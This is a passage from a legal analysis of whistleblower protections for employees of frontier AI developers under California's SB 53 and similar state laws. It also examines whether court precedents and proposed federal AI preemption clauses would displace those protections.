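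An employee can also ask a court for a temporary injunction while her case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if it has reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief may be the most valuable part of the section for an employee who would otherwise wait years for a judgment. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

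The court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The section does not mention back pay, reinstatement, damages for lost equity or a reward for the report. Its remedies are cumulative with those under other California laws, so an employee seeking money for her losses would normally bring other claims as well.

### The general law behind SB 53

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the state's main whistleblower statute, and it protects far more people than SB 53 does. According to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations, it covers employees of any private or public employer. They are protected when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide for employees, adds that workers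 who refuse to do something illegal are also protected.

The section also protects reports to a wider set of recipients. As quoted by Shouse Law Group, a law firm, it covers disclosure to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over the employee, and to any employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. It also covers testimony before a public body. The firm puts the civil fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the employer must meet the same clear and convincing standard as in section 1107.1. The legislature evidently took SB 53's standard from this older law.

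SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of the act under section 1102.5. Before 2026, a salesperson who learned that her company had misled the public about catastrophic risk might have struggled to name a law it had broken. SB 53 makes materially misleading statements about that risk unlawful, so she can now report them to a government agency under section 1102.5, even though section 1107.1 doesn't cover her.

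Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because it requires a suspected violation. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but the company has followed its framework and described the risk honestly. A safety researcher could report this under section 1107.1, but a salesperson, who is not covered by that section, would have no protection. Beyond the general law, SB 53 mainly gives covered employees this right to report lawful dangers, along with the contract ban, the notice and the anonymous channel. A covered employee reporting a violation may be better off also relying on section 1102.5, which lets her go to any government agency.

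### New York

#### Labor Law section 740

New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, has protected private-sector workers since 1984, but the protection was weak until recently. A worker had to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. In October 2021 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that changed this test and the group of people the statute covers.

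Under New York's amended whistleblower law, a worker now needs only a reasonable belief that the employer has violated the law or that a substantial and specific danger is possible, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) reported that the law also protects independent contractors and former employees. Employers may not threaten a worker's future employment or threaten to contact immigration authorities about her.

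Suppose a developer hires a contractor in New York to test whether a model can help users work with pathogens. She can claim protection for reporting a danger she finds, even if it breaks no law and falls short of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In California, neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 would cover her.

The New York law's main limit is that a worker ordinarily has to raise a problem with her employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including where she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem. Under SB 53, by contrast, a covered employee can go straight to the attorney general. The 2021 amendments to the New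 York law extended the time for bringing a claim from one year to two and require employers to post a notice of workers' rights. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, but Section 740 does not.

#### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains no employee protections of its own. Accounts differ on this point, partly because the legislature rewrote the act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the article added by the 2025 bill and replaced it. *S. 8828* became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

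The new article's ten sections, 1420 to 1429, cover definitions, transparency, incident reporting, loss of equity, the relation to other duties, scope, exceptions, violations, developer disclosures and rulemaking. None concerns retaliation, and the definitions do not include a covered employee. The omission looks deliberate. New York's legislative findings follow California's, often word for word, but leave out the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency. California also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, while New York's matching clause exempts only incident reports and risk assessments.

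AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists protections for employees who report safety concerns among the law's contents, but the enacted text does not support that entry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares state whistleblower provisions in detail and names California and Illinois, but not New York.

The RAISE Act still helps workers indirectly. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so workers can report a breach under section 740 as a violation of law. The act also preserves rights under existing law and requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from companies.

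### Illinois

Illinois has employee protections in two places. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's section 1107.1, including its definition of a covered employee, its two grounds for a report, its ban on contracts that prevent reporting, its notice requirement and its anonymous reporting channel. It also adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports.

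Section 20 of the Illinois act does not shift the burden of proof or provide for injunctions or attorney's fees. The act's civil penalties apply to large developers that fail in their publication, audit, reporting or framework duties, but not to retaliation. The act also states that it does not give individuals a right to sue over violations (a private right of action). A covered employee who lost her job for reporting a danger would therefore have to sue under another law.

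The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which applies to employees generally, already bars retaliation against an employee who reports a good-faith belief that her employer is violating the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may report to a supervisor or a government agency, among others. The Act therefore protects a salesperson at an AI company in Illinois who reports a danger that breaks no law, a protection her counterpart in California lacks.

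SB 315 adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses, in good faith, a violation of the new AI act. The Whistleblower Act's general paragraphs on violations and dangers specify who must receive the disclosure, but the new sentence does not, so an employee who told a journalist about a violation could claim protection. Courts may read the sentence more narrowly, and it would not protect an employee who told a journalist about a danger that broke no law. It also covers relatively little until 1 January 2028, when the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins.

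The act also appears to contain a drafting error. The legislature meant to exempt covered employees' reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The whistleblower provisions are in section 20, but the exemption refers to reports under section 30, which doesn't concern employee reports. A court would probably correct the mistake, but until a court or the legislature does, an employee can't be certain that her report would stay out of public files.

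### Connecticut

Connecticut's rules are newer and weaker than California's. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026. It covers developers that do business in the state and defines a covered employee much as California does. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal channel, and must give "reasonable updates" instead of monthly ones. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk omits California's third category, a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

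Connecticut's AI act forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish an employee for protected activity. This is narrower than a ban on retaliation, which is how summaries such as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describe it. A company that had no such policy and fired someone anyway could argue that it had not violated this section. The employee would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the AI act leaves in place.

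The state attorney general can collect a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. That sum would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though the attorney general can also seek an injunction. CBIA, a Connecticut business group, argues in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that existing employee protections were already robust, and reports that it worked with lawmakers to limit the scope of the new provisions.

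### Utah's HB 286, which failed

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have protected more workers than SB 53 does, with stronger remedies. The whistleblower provisions in its 28 January substitute would have covered any employee of a frontier developer, regardless of their duties. The White House opposed the bill, and it failed in 2026.

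Under Utah's bill, an employee could report an act that she reasonably believed violated the bill's safety duties or posed a specific and substantial threat to public health or safety, or to the health or safety of a child. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not tie that threat to a catastrophic risk, so a danger to a single child could qualify. The bill protected written reports to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and reports through the company's internal process, but not reports to the federal government or the press. It also protected employees who gave evidence in an investigation based on their report, and it barred the office from revealing who had reported, except in criminal cases.

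An employee who won could get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, actual damages and her legal costs. Her case would have been harder to prove than in California, because she had to show that the company acted against her for making the report, and the burden of proof never shifted to the employer. The bill also let a company recover its legal fees if her suit had no reasonable basis or she had knowingly or recklessly given false information. That would discourage baseless claims, but it might also make an employee with a weak but honest case hesitate to sue a company with far more money.

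### The state laws compared

The table sets out these laws by the four parts of a whistleblower law.

| Law and status | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | If the employer retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1107.1 (SB 53), in force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, covered colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit, burden shifts to developer; injunction; attorney's fees |
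| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | Any employee | Suspected violation of law | Any government agency, superior, colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit, burden shifts to employer; fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Suspected violation of law; substantial and specific danger | Employer, then usually a public body | Claim within two years |
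| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No employee provisions | None | None | None |
| Illinois AI act, section 20, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same grounds as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus state emergency agency | No remedy in the act |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15, in force; AI sentence from 1 January 2027 | Any employee | Suspected violation of law; substantial and specific danger; violation of the AI act | Government agency or superior; no recipient specified for the AI act | Retaliation is unlawful under that act |
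| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, section 2, in force | Mainly employees with duties like those in SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk | No external recipients specified | State penalty of up to $1,000; injunction |
| Utah HB 286, failed in 2026 | Any employee of a frontier developer | Threat to public safety or to a child; violation of the bill | State AI office, internal process | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |

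### Use of SB 53's protections since January 2026

The California attorney general does not have to publish any figures on employee reports until 2027, so there is no official count of how many covered employees used the law in its first year. The public records exemption prevents journalists from obtaining the reports and counting them. Court records would normally show a lawsuit, but an employee who reports a danger and keeps her job has nothing to sue over, and a dispute can end in a private settlement.

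Beginning on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report need not count disclosures that employees made only to their own company or to a federal authority, or record how many employees suffered retaliation. Because there are so few frontier developers, each with so few covered employees, the attorney general may have to keep the aggregated information vague to avoid identifying someone.

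## How courts have treated state whistleblower claims under other federal laws

Because Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules, no court has had to decide whether such a law displaces a state whistleblower protection. The closest precedents come from nuclear power and aviation. The federal government regulates safety closely in both industries, and Congress has given their workers a federal remedy against retaliation. Some workers sued under state law, and their employers argued that federal law barred the suits.

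### English v. General Electric

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric (GE) nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. In February 1984 she complained to GE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about safety violations, including co-workers' failure to clean up radioactive spills. Frustrated by GE's response, she deliberately did not clean a table contaminated with uranium. She marked the spots with red tape and showed them to her supervisor a few days later. GE charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and ended her employment that July.

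Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act already barred nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who reported safety violations. A worker had 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who could order reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages. An administrative judge found that GE had broken this law, but the Secretary dismissed English's complaint because she had filed it too late. In 1987 she sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that GE had removed her from the laboratory under guard, kept her under constant surveillance and isolated her from colleagues even at lunch. The lower courts dismissed her claim as preempted.

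GE's broadest argument was field preemption. The Supreme Court had concluded in 1983 that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, and GE claimed that this field included every state remedy for retaliation against a nuclear whistleblower. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that Section 210's main purpose was to protect employees and that Congress had put the Labor Department, not the nuclear regulator, in charge of it. GE's theory would also have blocked state prosecution of an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower.

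English argued that state laws with no safety purpose always fall outside the field. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* took her side. The Court rejected that position too, because a state law can intrude on the field through its effects, whatever its purpose. But the effect must be "direct and substantial", and the Court found that the effect of English's claim was neither. A company facing such suits might change its safety practices to avoid complaints, but the suits punish retaliation rather than the safety decisions themselves. The Court had previously allowed an award of punitive damages under state law over escaped plutonium, and such awards put far more pressure on safety decisions.

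GE also argued that three details of section 210 conflicted with a state claim:

- Congress denied the federal remedy to workers who deliberately cause a safety violation. GE took this to mean that such workers should have no remedy at all. The Court replied that the exclusion limits only the federal remedy, and that the administrative judge had cleared English of a deliberate violation anyway.
- Section 210 gives the Secretary no general power to award punitive damages, which English wanted. The Court held that a state claim does not ordinarily fail just because it exposes an employer to more liability than federal law does.
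- The federal deadlines are short. GE warned that workers with longer to sue under state law would skip the federal complaint and leave regulators unaware of dangers. The Court saw some force in this, but it noted that many workers suffer retaliation because they have already told federal regulators, and it considered the remaining risk too speculative.

The ruling gives state whistleblower laws only limited support. Everyone agreed that Congress had written no express preemption clause, so the Court did not have to interpret one. English's claim also rested on a general tort unrelated to nuclear safety. California's section 1107.1, by contrast, is part of an act about catastrophic AI risk, so a court could easily find that it has a safety purpose. If federal law ever occupied the field of frontier AI safety, that section would be more vulnerable to preemption than section 1102.5, which covers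 every employer. Defenders of section 1107.1 could still argue that it affects safety decisions as indirectly as English's claim did, because its retaliation ban regulates how a company treats an employee who reports a danger.

### The airline clause and the refusal to fly

Airline cases show how courts handle an express preemption clause. The 1978 Airline Deregulation Act preempts state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In 2000 Congress added the Whistleblower Protection Program, which protects airline employees who report safety violations to their employer or the federal government. Employees file complaints under the program with the Secretary of Labor. The Ninth Circuit held that they have no right to sue the airline under it, in a case summarized in Proskauer's *Williams v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2007). Congress did not say whether employees could still sue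 under state law.

The Eighth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide that question, and it ruled for the airline in *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002). Omni had assigned Anna Botz, a flight attendant, to work both legs of a round trip between Alaska and Japan. She believed this would break a federal rule limiting a flight attendant's duty period to 20 hours, and an employee of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told her he agreed. She refused the assignment but offered to fly if the FAA employee changed his mind. Omni fired her for insubordination. She sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, which protects workers who report suspected violations or refuse orders they reasonably think are unlawful.

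The court gave "related to" a very broad meaning, as the Supreme Court had done in *Morales*. Federal rules set a minimum number of flight attendants, so one attendant's refusal to work can force an airline to cancel a flight. Minnesota's law therefore affected airline service, even though it applied to all employers. The court also treated the new federal program as strong evidence that Congress wanted a single national system for air-safety complaints. Botz objected that Congress could easily have made the federal remedy exclusive. The court answered that Congress knew how broadly courts read the airline clause, and would have mentioned preemption only if it wanted state claims to survive.

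The airline statute also has a savings clause, which supported Botz's claim. It provides that the statute's remedies are "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". The court gave the savings clause no weight against the express preemption clause, because the Supreme Court had already called it a relic of the period before Congress preempted state airline laws.

### Employees who reported after the fact

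Michael Branche was AirTran's only aircraft inspector at Tampa airport. In the summer of 2001 he told the FAA that unqualified staff had run an overheating engine at high power to test it. Within weeks AirTran accused him of falsifying his time card and fired him, and he sued under Florida's whistleblower act. In *Branche v. Airtran Airways, Inc.* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit called the preemption question close but let his claim proceed.

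The judges read "service" fairly broadly, to cover whatever passengers bargain for, including ticketing and meals as well as the flight. They excluded safety because airlines do not compete on it and every ticket implies it. They accepted that grounding a plane affects service, but Branche had reported an improper test after it happened, and the likely result was an investigation, not a canceled flight. They and the Eighth Circuit drew opposite inferences from the federal program. By the time Congress created it, most courts that had considered the question had allowed state retaliation claims by airline workers, so Congress's silence could just as well mean that it accepted those rulings.

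The Third Circuit's *Gary v. The Air Group, Inc.* (2005) reached the same result. Ray Gary, a co-pilot on a small private jet, told his supervisor that a newly hired pilot was unqualified and unsafe. The company fired Gary a few hours later. His report could not have grounded a scheduled flight, since none was scheduled, and the court compared his suit to a "garden variety employment claim". The company also argued that New Jersey's whistleblower act would discourage employees from reporting to the FAA. The court replied that both the state act and the federal program exist to compensate workers after retaliation, so they can operate side by side.

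### Why the Eighth Circuit changed its mind

John Watson, a flight paramedic for the air-ambulance company Air Methods, reported that one pilot had made cell-phone videos in flight, that another had tried to take off with frost and ice on the aircraft, and that medical crew had sent text messages during critical phases of flight. He sued for wrongful discharge under Missouri common law, alleging that the company had suspended and then fired him for these reports. The trial judge dismissed the case because of *Botz*. A three-judge appeals panel affirmed, since one panel cannot overrule another (*Watson v. Air Methods Corp.*, 2016, via Justia). The full court then reheard the case.

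Air Methods had a serious argument for preemption. It claimed that Watson would have to prove an actual violation of federal safety rules to win under Missouri law. State courts would then interpret those rules, perhaps differently in each state, and airlines would have to adjust their operations to the rulings.

The full Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Watson v. Air Methods Corporation* (2017). A worker who wins such a suit gets a remedy for losing his job, and the court does not order the airline to change how it flies. The judges compared these claims to minimum wage and discrimination laws, which affect an airline's costs but not the terms it offers passengers. They also noted that the Third, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover 15 states and more than a third of the US population, had allowed these suits for years, yet Air Methods produced no evidence of a significant effect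 on service there.

The court also dropped its earlier view of the federal program. If the 1978 clause had always covered these claims, airline whistleblowers could not have sued over retaliation during the 22 years before Congress created the program, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that. A law that preempted state AI rules without creating a federal whistleblower remedy would raise the same doubt, although clear wording could overcome it.

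*Watson* is more useful to state lawyers because the court ruled for the worker based on the plain wording of the preemption clause, without applying a presumption against preemption. But the decision overruled *Botz* only for reports made after the fact, so the part of *Botz* about refusing to fly still stands in the Eighth Circuit. The court also declined to consider whether federal aviation law preempted Watson's claim by implication, because the company had raised that argument too late.

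### The California claim that failed

Martin Ventress, a flight engineer, alleged that Japan Airlines had sent him for unnecessary psychiatric evaluations and kept him from working after he questioned a captain's medical fitness to fly. The trial court at first followed *Botz* and dismissed his claims, according to an order published by Justia. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2010, holding that the Airline Deregulation Act did not preempt them, but implied preemption later defeated his claim under California's section 1102.5.

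Four years later, in *Ventress v. Japan Airlines*, the Ninth Circuit held that a different statute, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, preempted the same claims. That act has no express preemption clause on air safety, but federal regulators had written detailed rules on the medical fitness of flight crew. The airline claimed legitimate reasons for its treatment of Ventress. To decide whether those reasons were genuine, a jury would have had to judge whether he and the captain were medically fit to fly. The court considered that a federal question. It called the claims "backdoor challenges" to safety decisions, but stressed that federal law did not bar every retaliation claim by aviation workers. One judge would have decided the appeal without reaching preemption.

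English's claim survived in a field that federal law also occupied, so preemption can depend as much on what a jury must decide as on the field. Suppose that a federal agency issues detailed rules for testing whether models can help someone make a pathogen. An engineer in San Francisco reports that her company's tests are unsound, and the company fires her, claiming that her own testing was incompetent. Under section 1107.1, the company would have to prove that reason by clear and convincing evidence, so the court would have to examine the quality of the tests. The company could then cite *Ventress* to argue that federal law preempts her claim. If it claimed instead that it was cutting costs, the court could examine its budget without evaluating the tests.

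### How the precedents would apply to AI

#### The subject of the clause

A clause with broad linking words such as "related to" can preempt laws that apply to every business. In 1995, the Supreme Court held that the airline clause preempted claims under a general Illinois consumer fraud statute. A similar AI clause could therefore preempt Section 1102.5 even though that section covers all employers.

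The airline workers won largely because the preemption clause concerned prices, routes and services, which are commercial matters. The same reasoning could work against AI workers if Congress preempted state laws related to the safety or catastrophic risks of frontier models, because a statute that protects reports of catastrophic risk is plainly related to that subject. Under *Morales*, a state law can also be preempted for referring to the subject Congress preempted, even without a large effect on it. Section 1107.1, unlike section 1102.5, refers to catastrophic risk by name.

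#### The employment relationship

In *Watson*, the Eighth Circuit quoted a distinction between state laws that regulate how an airline performs its service and those that regulate how it behaves as an employer. A ban on firing someone for a report regulates the company as an employer, but a right to refuse work is harder to classify. If a safety engineer refused to approve a launch that she thought unlawful, and the launch slipped by a month, her claim would resemble Anna Botz's. If she instead told the attorney general after the launch that the company had skipped a test, her claim would be closer to Branche's. The Eleventh Circuit held that courts should assess such retaliation claims case by case, so the same state statute could protect her report but not her refusal.

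#### Federal and state remedies

A federal remedy does not by itself displace state remedies. In *English*, the Supreme Court required "special features" in the federal scheme before it would infer that Congress meant to displace them. It contrasted nuclear employment with federal labor relations law, which governs dealings between employers and unions from the first organizing drive to the final contract. That law preempts some state whistleblower claims. Two Atlantic City nightclub workers alleged in 2014 that their employer had retaliated against them for complaints about tips, wages and duties that their union contract prohibited. They sued under the same New Jersey act that protected Ray Gary, but a state appeals court held that federal labor law preempted their claims, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey's Whistleblower Law Not End Run Around Labor Law Preemption*.

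Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by specifying whether state retaliation claims survive. General language about other remedies may not be enough. Anna Botz lost despite such language, and the later courts that ruled for airline workers did not rely on it.

#### Recent rulings and the choice of court

*Figueroa v. JetBlue*, an Eleventh Circuit case dated 2 July 2026, concerned a passenger whom the airline had put on its internal no-fly list. According to the law firm Butler's *No-Fly Lists and Federal Preemption*, the court reads "service" broadly, and a plaintiff cannot avoid the preemption clause by presenting a challenge to an airline's service as ordinary negligence. The case did not involve retaliation, and the court in *Branche* had already read "service" broadly while still protecting the employee.

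The outcome may also depend on which court hears the case. Botz, Branche, Gary and Watson all sued in state court, and their employers moved the cases to federal court, generally because the two sides came from different states. A company based in California usually can't do this when a Californian sues it under state law, because both sides come from the same state and a preemption defense does not normally justify the move. Many disputes under SB 53 would therefore go before California state judges, who are not bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

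## Whether the proposed preemption clauses reach state whistleblower protections

The airline cases depended on a few words, and the proposals to preempt state AI laws also differ by a few words. The preemption clauses in the two House texts of 2026, section 121 of the June draft and section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, do not mention employees, whistleblowers or retaliation. Whether either clause would override SB 53's employee provisions depends on whether a court treats a ban on punishing a safety engineer as a rule about AI development or a rule about employment.

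A preemption clause could bar a covered employee from relying on section 1107.1, or it could leave that section in force but cancel the safety duties whose violation she may report. Courts can treat the employee provisions and the safety duties separately. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court examined four provisions of one state immigration law and held that federal law preempted three. SB 53 is easy to divide this way because the two sets of provisions are in separate codes.

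### The 2025 moratorium and its successors

The moratorium that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill was the most broadly worded of the proposals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that facilitate AI. At one stage negotiators cut its term from ten years to five.

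California had not yet enacted SB 53 when the Senate voted, but the moratorium's wording would cover most of it today. It is less clear whether it would cover the employee provisions. On a narrow reading, it would not reach section 1107.1, which regulates employers, because a ban on firing an engineer does not limit or restrict a model. The Institute for Law & AI read the moratorium more broadly, as preempting every state AI law that was not generally applicable. On that reading, it would preempt section 1107.1, which binds only frontier developers, but not section 1102.5. The institute adds that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", so covered employees would have received no federal right in exchange.

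Republican leaders in the House returned to the idea that autumn. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports on 17 November that they might attach preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump promoted the plan the next day and signed his executive order less than a month later.

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself preempts nothing, and the phrase gives little indication of what would happen to employee protections. A ban on retaliation places little burden on a company that does not retaliate. Annual notices and monthly updates require paperwork, so a drafter trying to reduce burdens might well start by removing them.

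Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is the first legislative text for a federal AI framework, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). It would preempt a different set of state laws, those that regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. If the statutory wording matches that description, the bill threatens section 1107.1 more than either House text does, because an anonymous channel for warnings is one way of managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 also defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. California could still argue that a retaliation ban is an employment rule, but the close resemblance between the bill's wording and SB 53's would make that argument harder.

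### Section 121 of the June 2026 draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could not establish, maintain or enforce such a law, so the clause would reach existing laws as well as new ones.

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Great American AI Act would have its greatest preemptive effect on the frontier AI laws of California (SB 53), New York and Illinois, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three. However, the forum's analysis does not separately address what would happen to these laws' employee provisions.

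Those provisions have a good chance of surviving. The clause preempts only state laws that regulate development, which is a narrower test than the airline statute's "related to". The draft defines a developer as an entity that sets the objectives for training a model and carries out or directs the training, which suggests that "development" means building the model rather than everything the developer does. The draft's findings support this reading, because they describe the purpose as letting the federal government set up testing, evaluation and oversight of models, none of which concerns how a company treats its staff.

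A company would answer that section 1107.1 applies only to businesses that have trained a frontier model, and that letting engineers take disputes about training to the attorney general will influence how companies train. It probably will, but section 121 has no wording about laws that merely affect development.

One of the draft's savings clauses preserves state laws of general applicability, which would include California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and most of the Illinois Whistleblower Act. It also preserves every remedy under state common law, so a dismissed engineer could still bring a wrongful discharge suit like the one John Watson brought in Missouri.

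Another clause preserves state laws applicable to "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. If a court decided that section 1107.1 did regulate development, this clause might save part of it. An engineer who reported that a model already on sale was giving dangerous help with pathogens could rely on state law, but a colleague who reported a skipped test before release could not. This distinction would be unfortunate, because insiders matter most before release.

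Most of the draft defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Section 121's own definition refers to making a model available for use, copying or combination with other software and does not mention a third party. California could therefore argue that, under this section, a company deploys a model as soon as it gives the model to its own staff. If that argument succeeded, state law would still apply to dangers from internal use.

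The same clause makes it unclear whether SB 53's safety duties would be preempted. A developer's report on a new model is due at release, which is arguably "upon" deployment. The safety framework mostly governs testing and decisions before release, so it is more likely to be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum says more generally that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from deployment.

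Section 121 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it, so California could normally enforce SB 53 again once the federal clause lapsed. It is less clear whether an engineer fired in the second year could sue under SB 53 in the fourth, assuming her filing deadline had not passed, because the expiry clause does not address such claims.

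On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Carson's objection is only partly fair for employee protections, since section 113 of the draft creates a federal protection of its own. The lawmakers' complaint has some force for employees, because someone deciding whether to report a danger cannot wait several years to learn whether section 1107.1 still protects her.

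### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the reference to development. Section 9 would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

- transparency, meaning disclosure by a developer, to a state, the public or any other person, of information about how it handles catastrophic risk, its test results, or features of its models that bear on that risk;
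- third-party auditing, meaning assessment by someone other than the developer of its risk practices or of its compliance with related requirements;
- incident reporting, meaning reports by a developer to a government body about safety incidents and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

Employee protection is not on the list, and the bill itself contains no employee protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". By that logic, states keep any function the act does not cover. But the summary also says the clause is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, without distinguishing among their provisions. A judge could reconcile the two statements by reading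 the clause to preempt only the parts of those statutes that deal with transparency, audits and incidents. The RAISE Act has no employee provisions, so its inclusion fits that reading.

#### The bans on retaliation and on silencing contracts

California would first point to the words "by a developer" in Section 9, which covers disclosures and incident reports that a developer makes. A worker who writes to the attorney general acts on her own behalf, often against her employer's wishes. The state's bans on retaliating against her and on contracts that bind her to silence don't require the company to disclose anything. California could also rely on the phrase "with respect to", which ties the obligations Section 9 covers to a subject area. The Supreme Court relied on the same phrase in the trucking statute when it let the owner of a towed car sue.

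The company's lawyers could reply that a corporation acts only through people. A safety engineer whose job includes handling incidents may be the person through whom the company would report one, so a law that governs her reports also governs the company's. This argument is strongest against the contract ban, which reduces the company's control over what information gets out. Even there, the decision to disclose belongs to the employee, and the company's only duty is to leave her free to make it.

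They could also use California's argument against it. If the engineer is not the developer, she is "a person other than its developer", and the auditing area covers assessments by such people. An engineer who tells the attorney general that her company skipped a required test has, in a sense, assessed its compliance. A court would probably reject this argument. The area's heading refers to auditing and independent verification, and its examples include certification, accreditation and access to model weights, all of which suggest formal reviews. A retaliation ban also doesn't require a company to undergo an assessment.

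The two bans would probably survive section 9, and so would their counterparts in Illinois and Connecticut. If a court disagreed, section 1107.1 would not escape preemption just because employees enforce it through private lawsuits. The airline clause also refers to what states may "enforce", and the Supreme Court has applied it to suits by private customers.

#### Notices, briefings and monthly updates

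SB 53's anonymous channel is more exposed to preemption because a large developer must send monthly updates to the person who reported. Suppose an employee warns that a model's safeguards fail when users write in a particular language, and the company replies that it has repeated the test and added a filter. The company, as a developer, is then disclosing to a "person" how it assesses and mitigates a catastrophic risk, so the transparency area, read literally, covers the reply.

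California could reasonably answer that "other person" means other outsiders, because the phrase follows "any State" and "member of the public", and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it. On that reading, section 9 would not cover a message that stays inside the company. Section 9 also covers only "substantive" obligations, a term the bill doesn't define, so the state could argue that a duty to send updates is procedural and falls outside the section. The outcome is hard to predict, but the monthly update is the part of SB 53's employee provisions most likely to be preempted.

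Without the update, an employee may not know whether the company fixed the problem or ignored her, so she would have less reason to take the matter to the attorney general and less evidence if she did. The reporting channel would probably remain, since a duty to accept reports is not a duty to disclose. The quarterly briefing for officers and directors is less likely to be preempted than the update because the company is informing its own leadership. The notice of employees' rights is even less likely to be preempted because it covers the law and contains little or nothing about models.

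#### What the savings clause for general laws does

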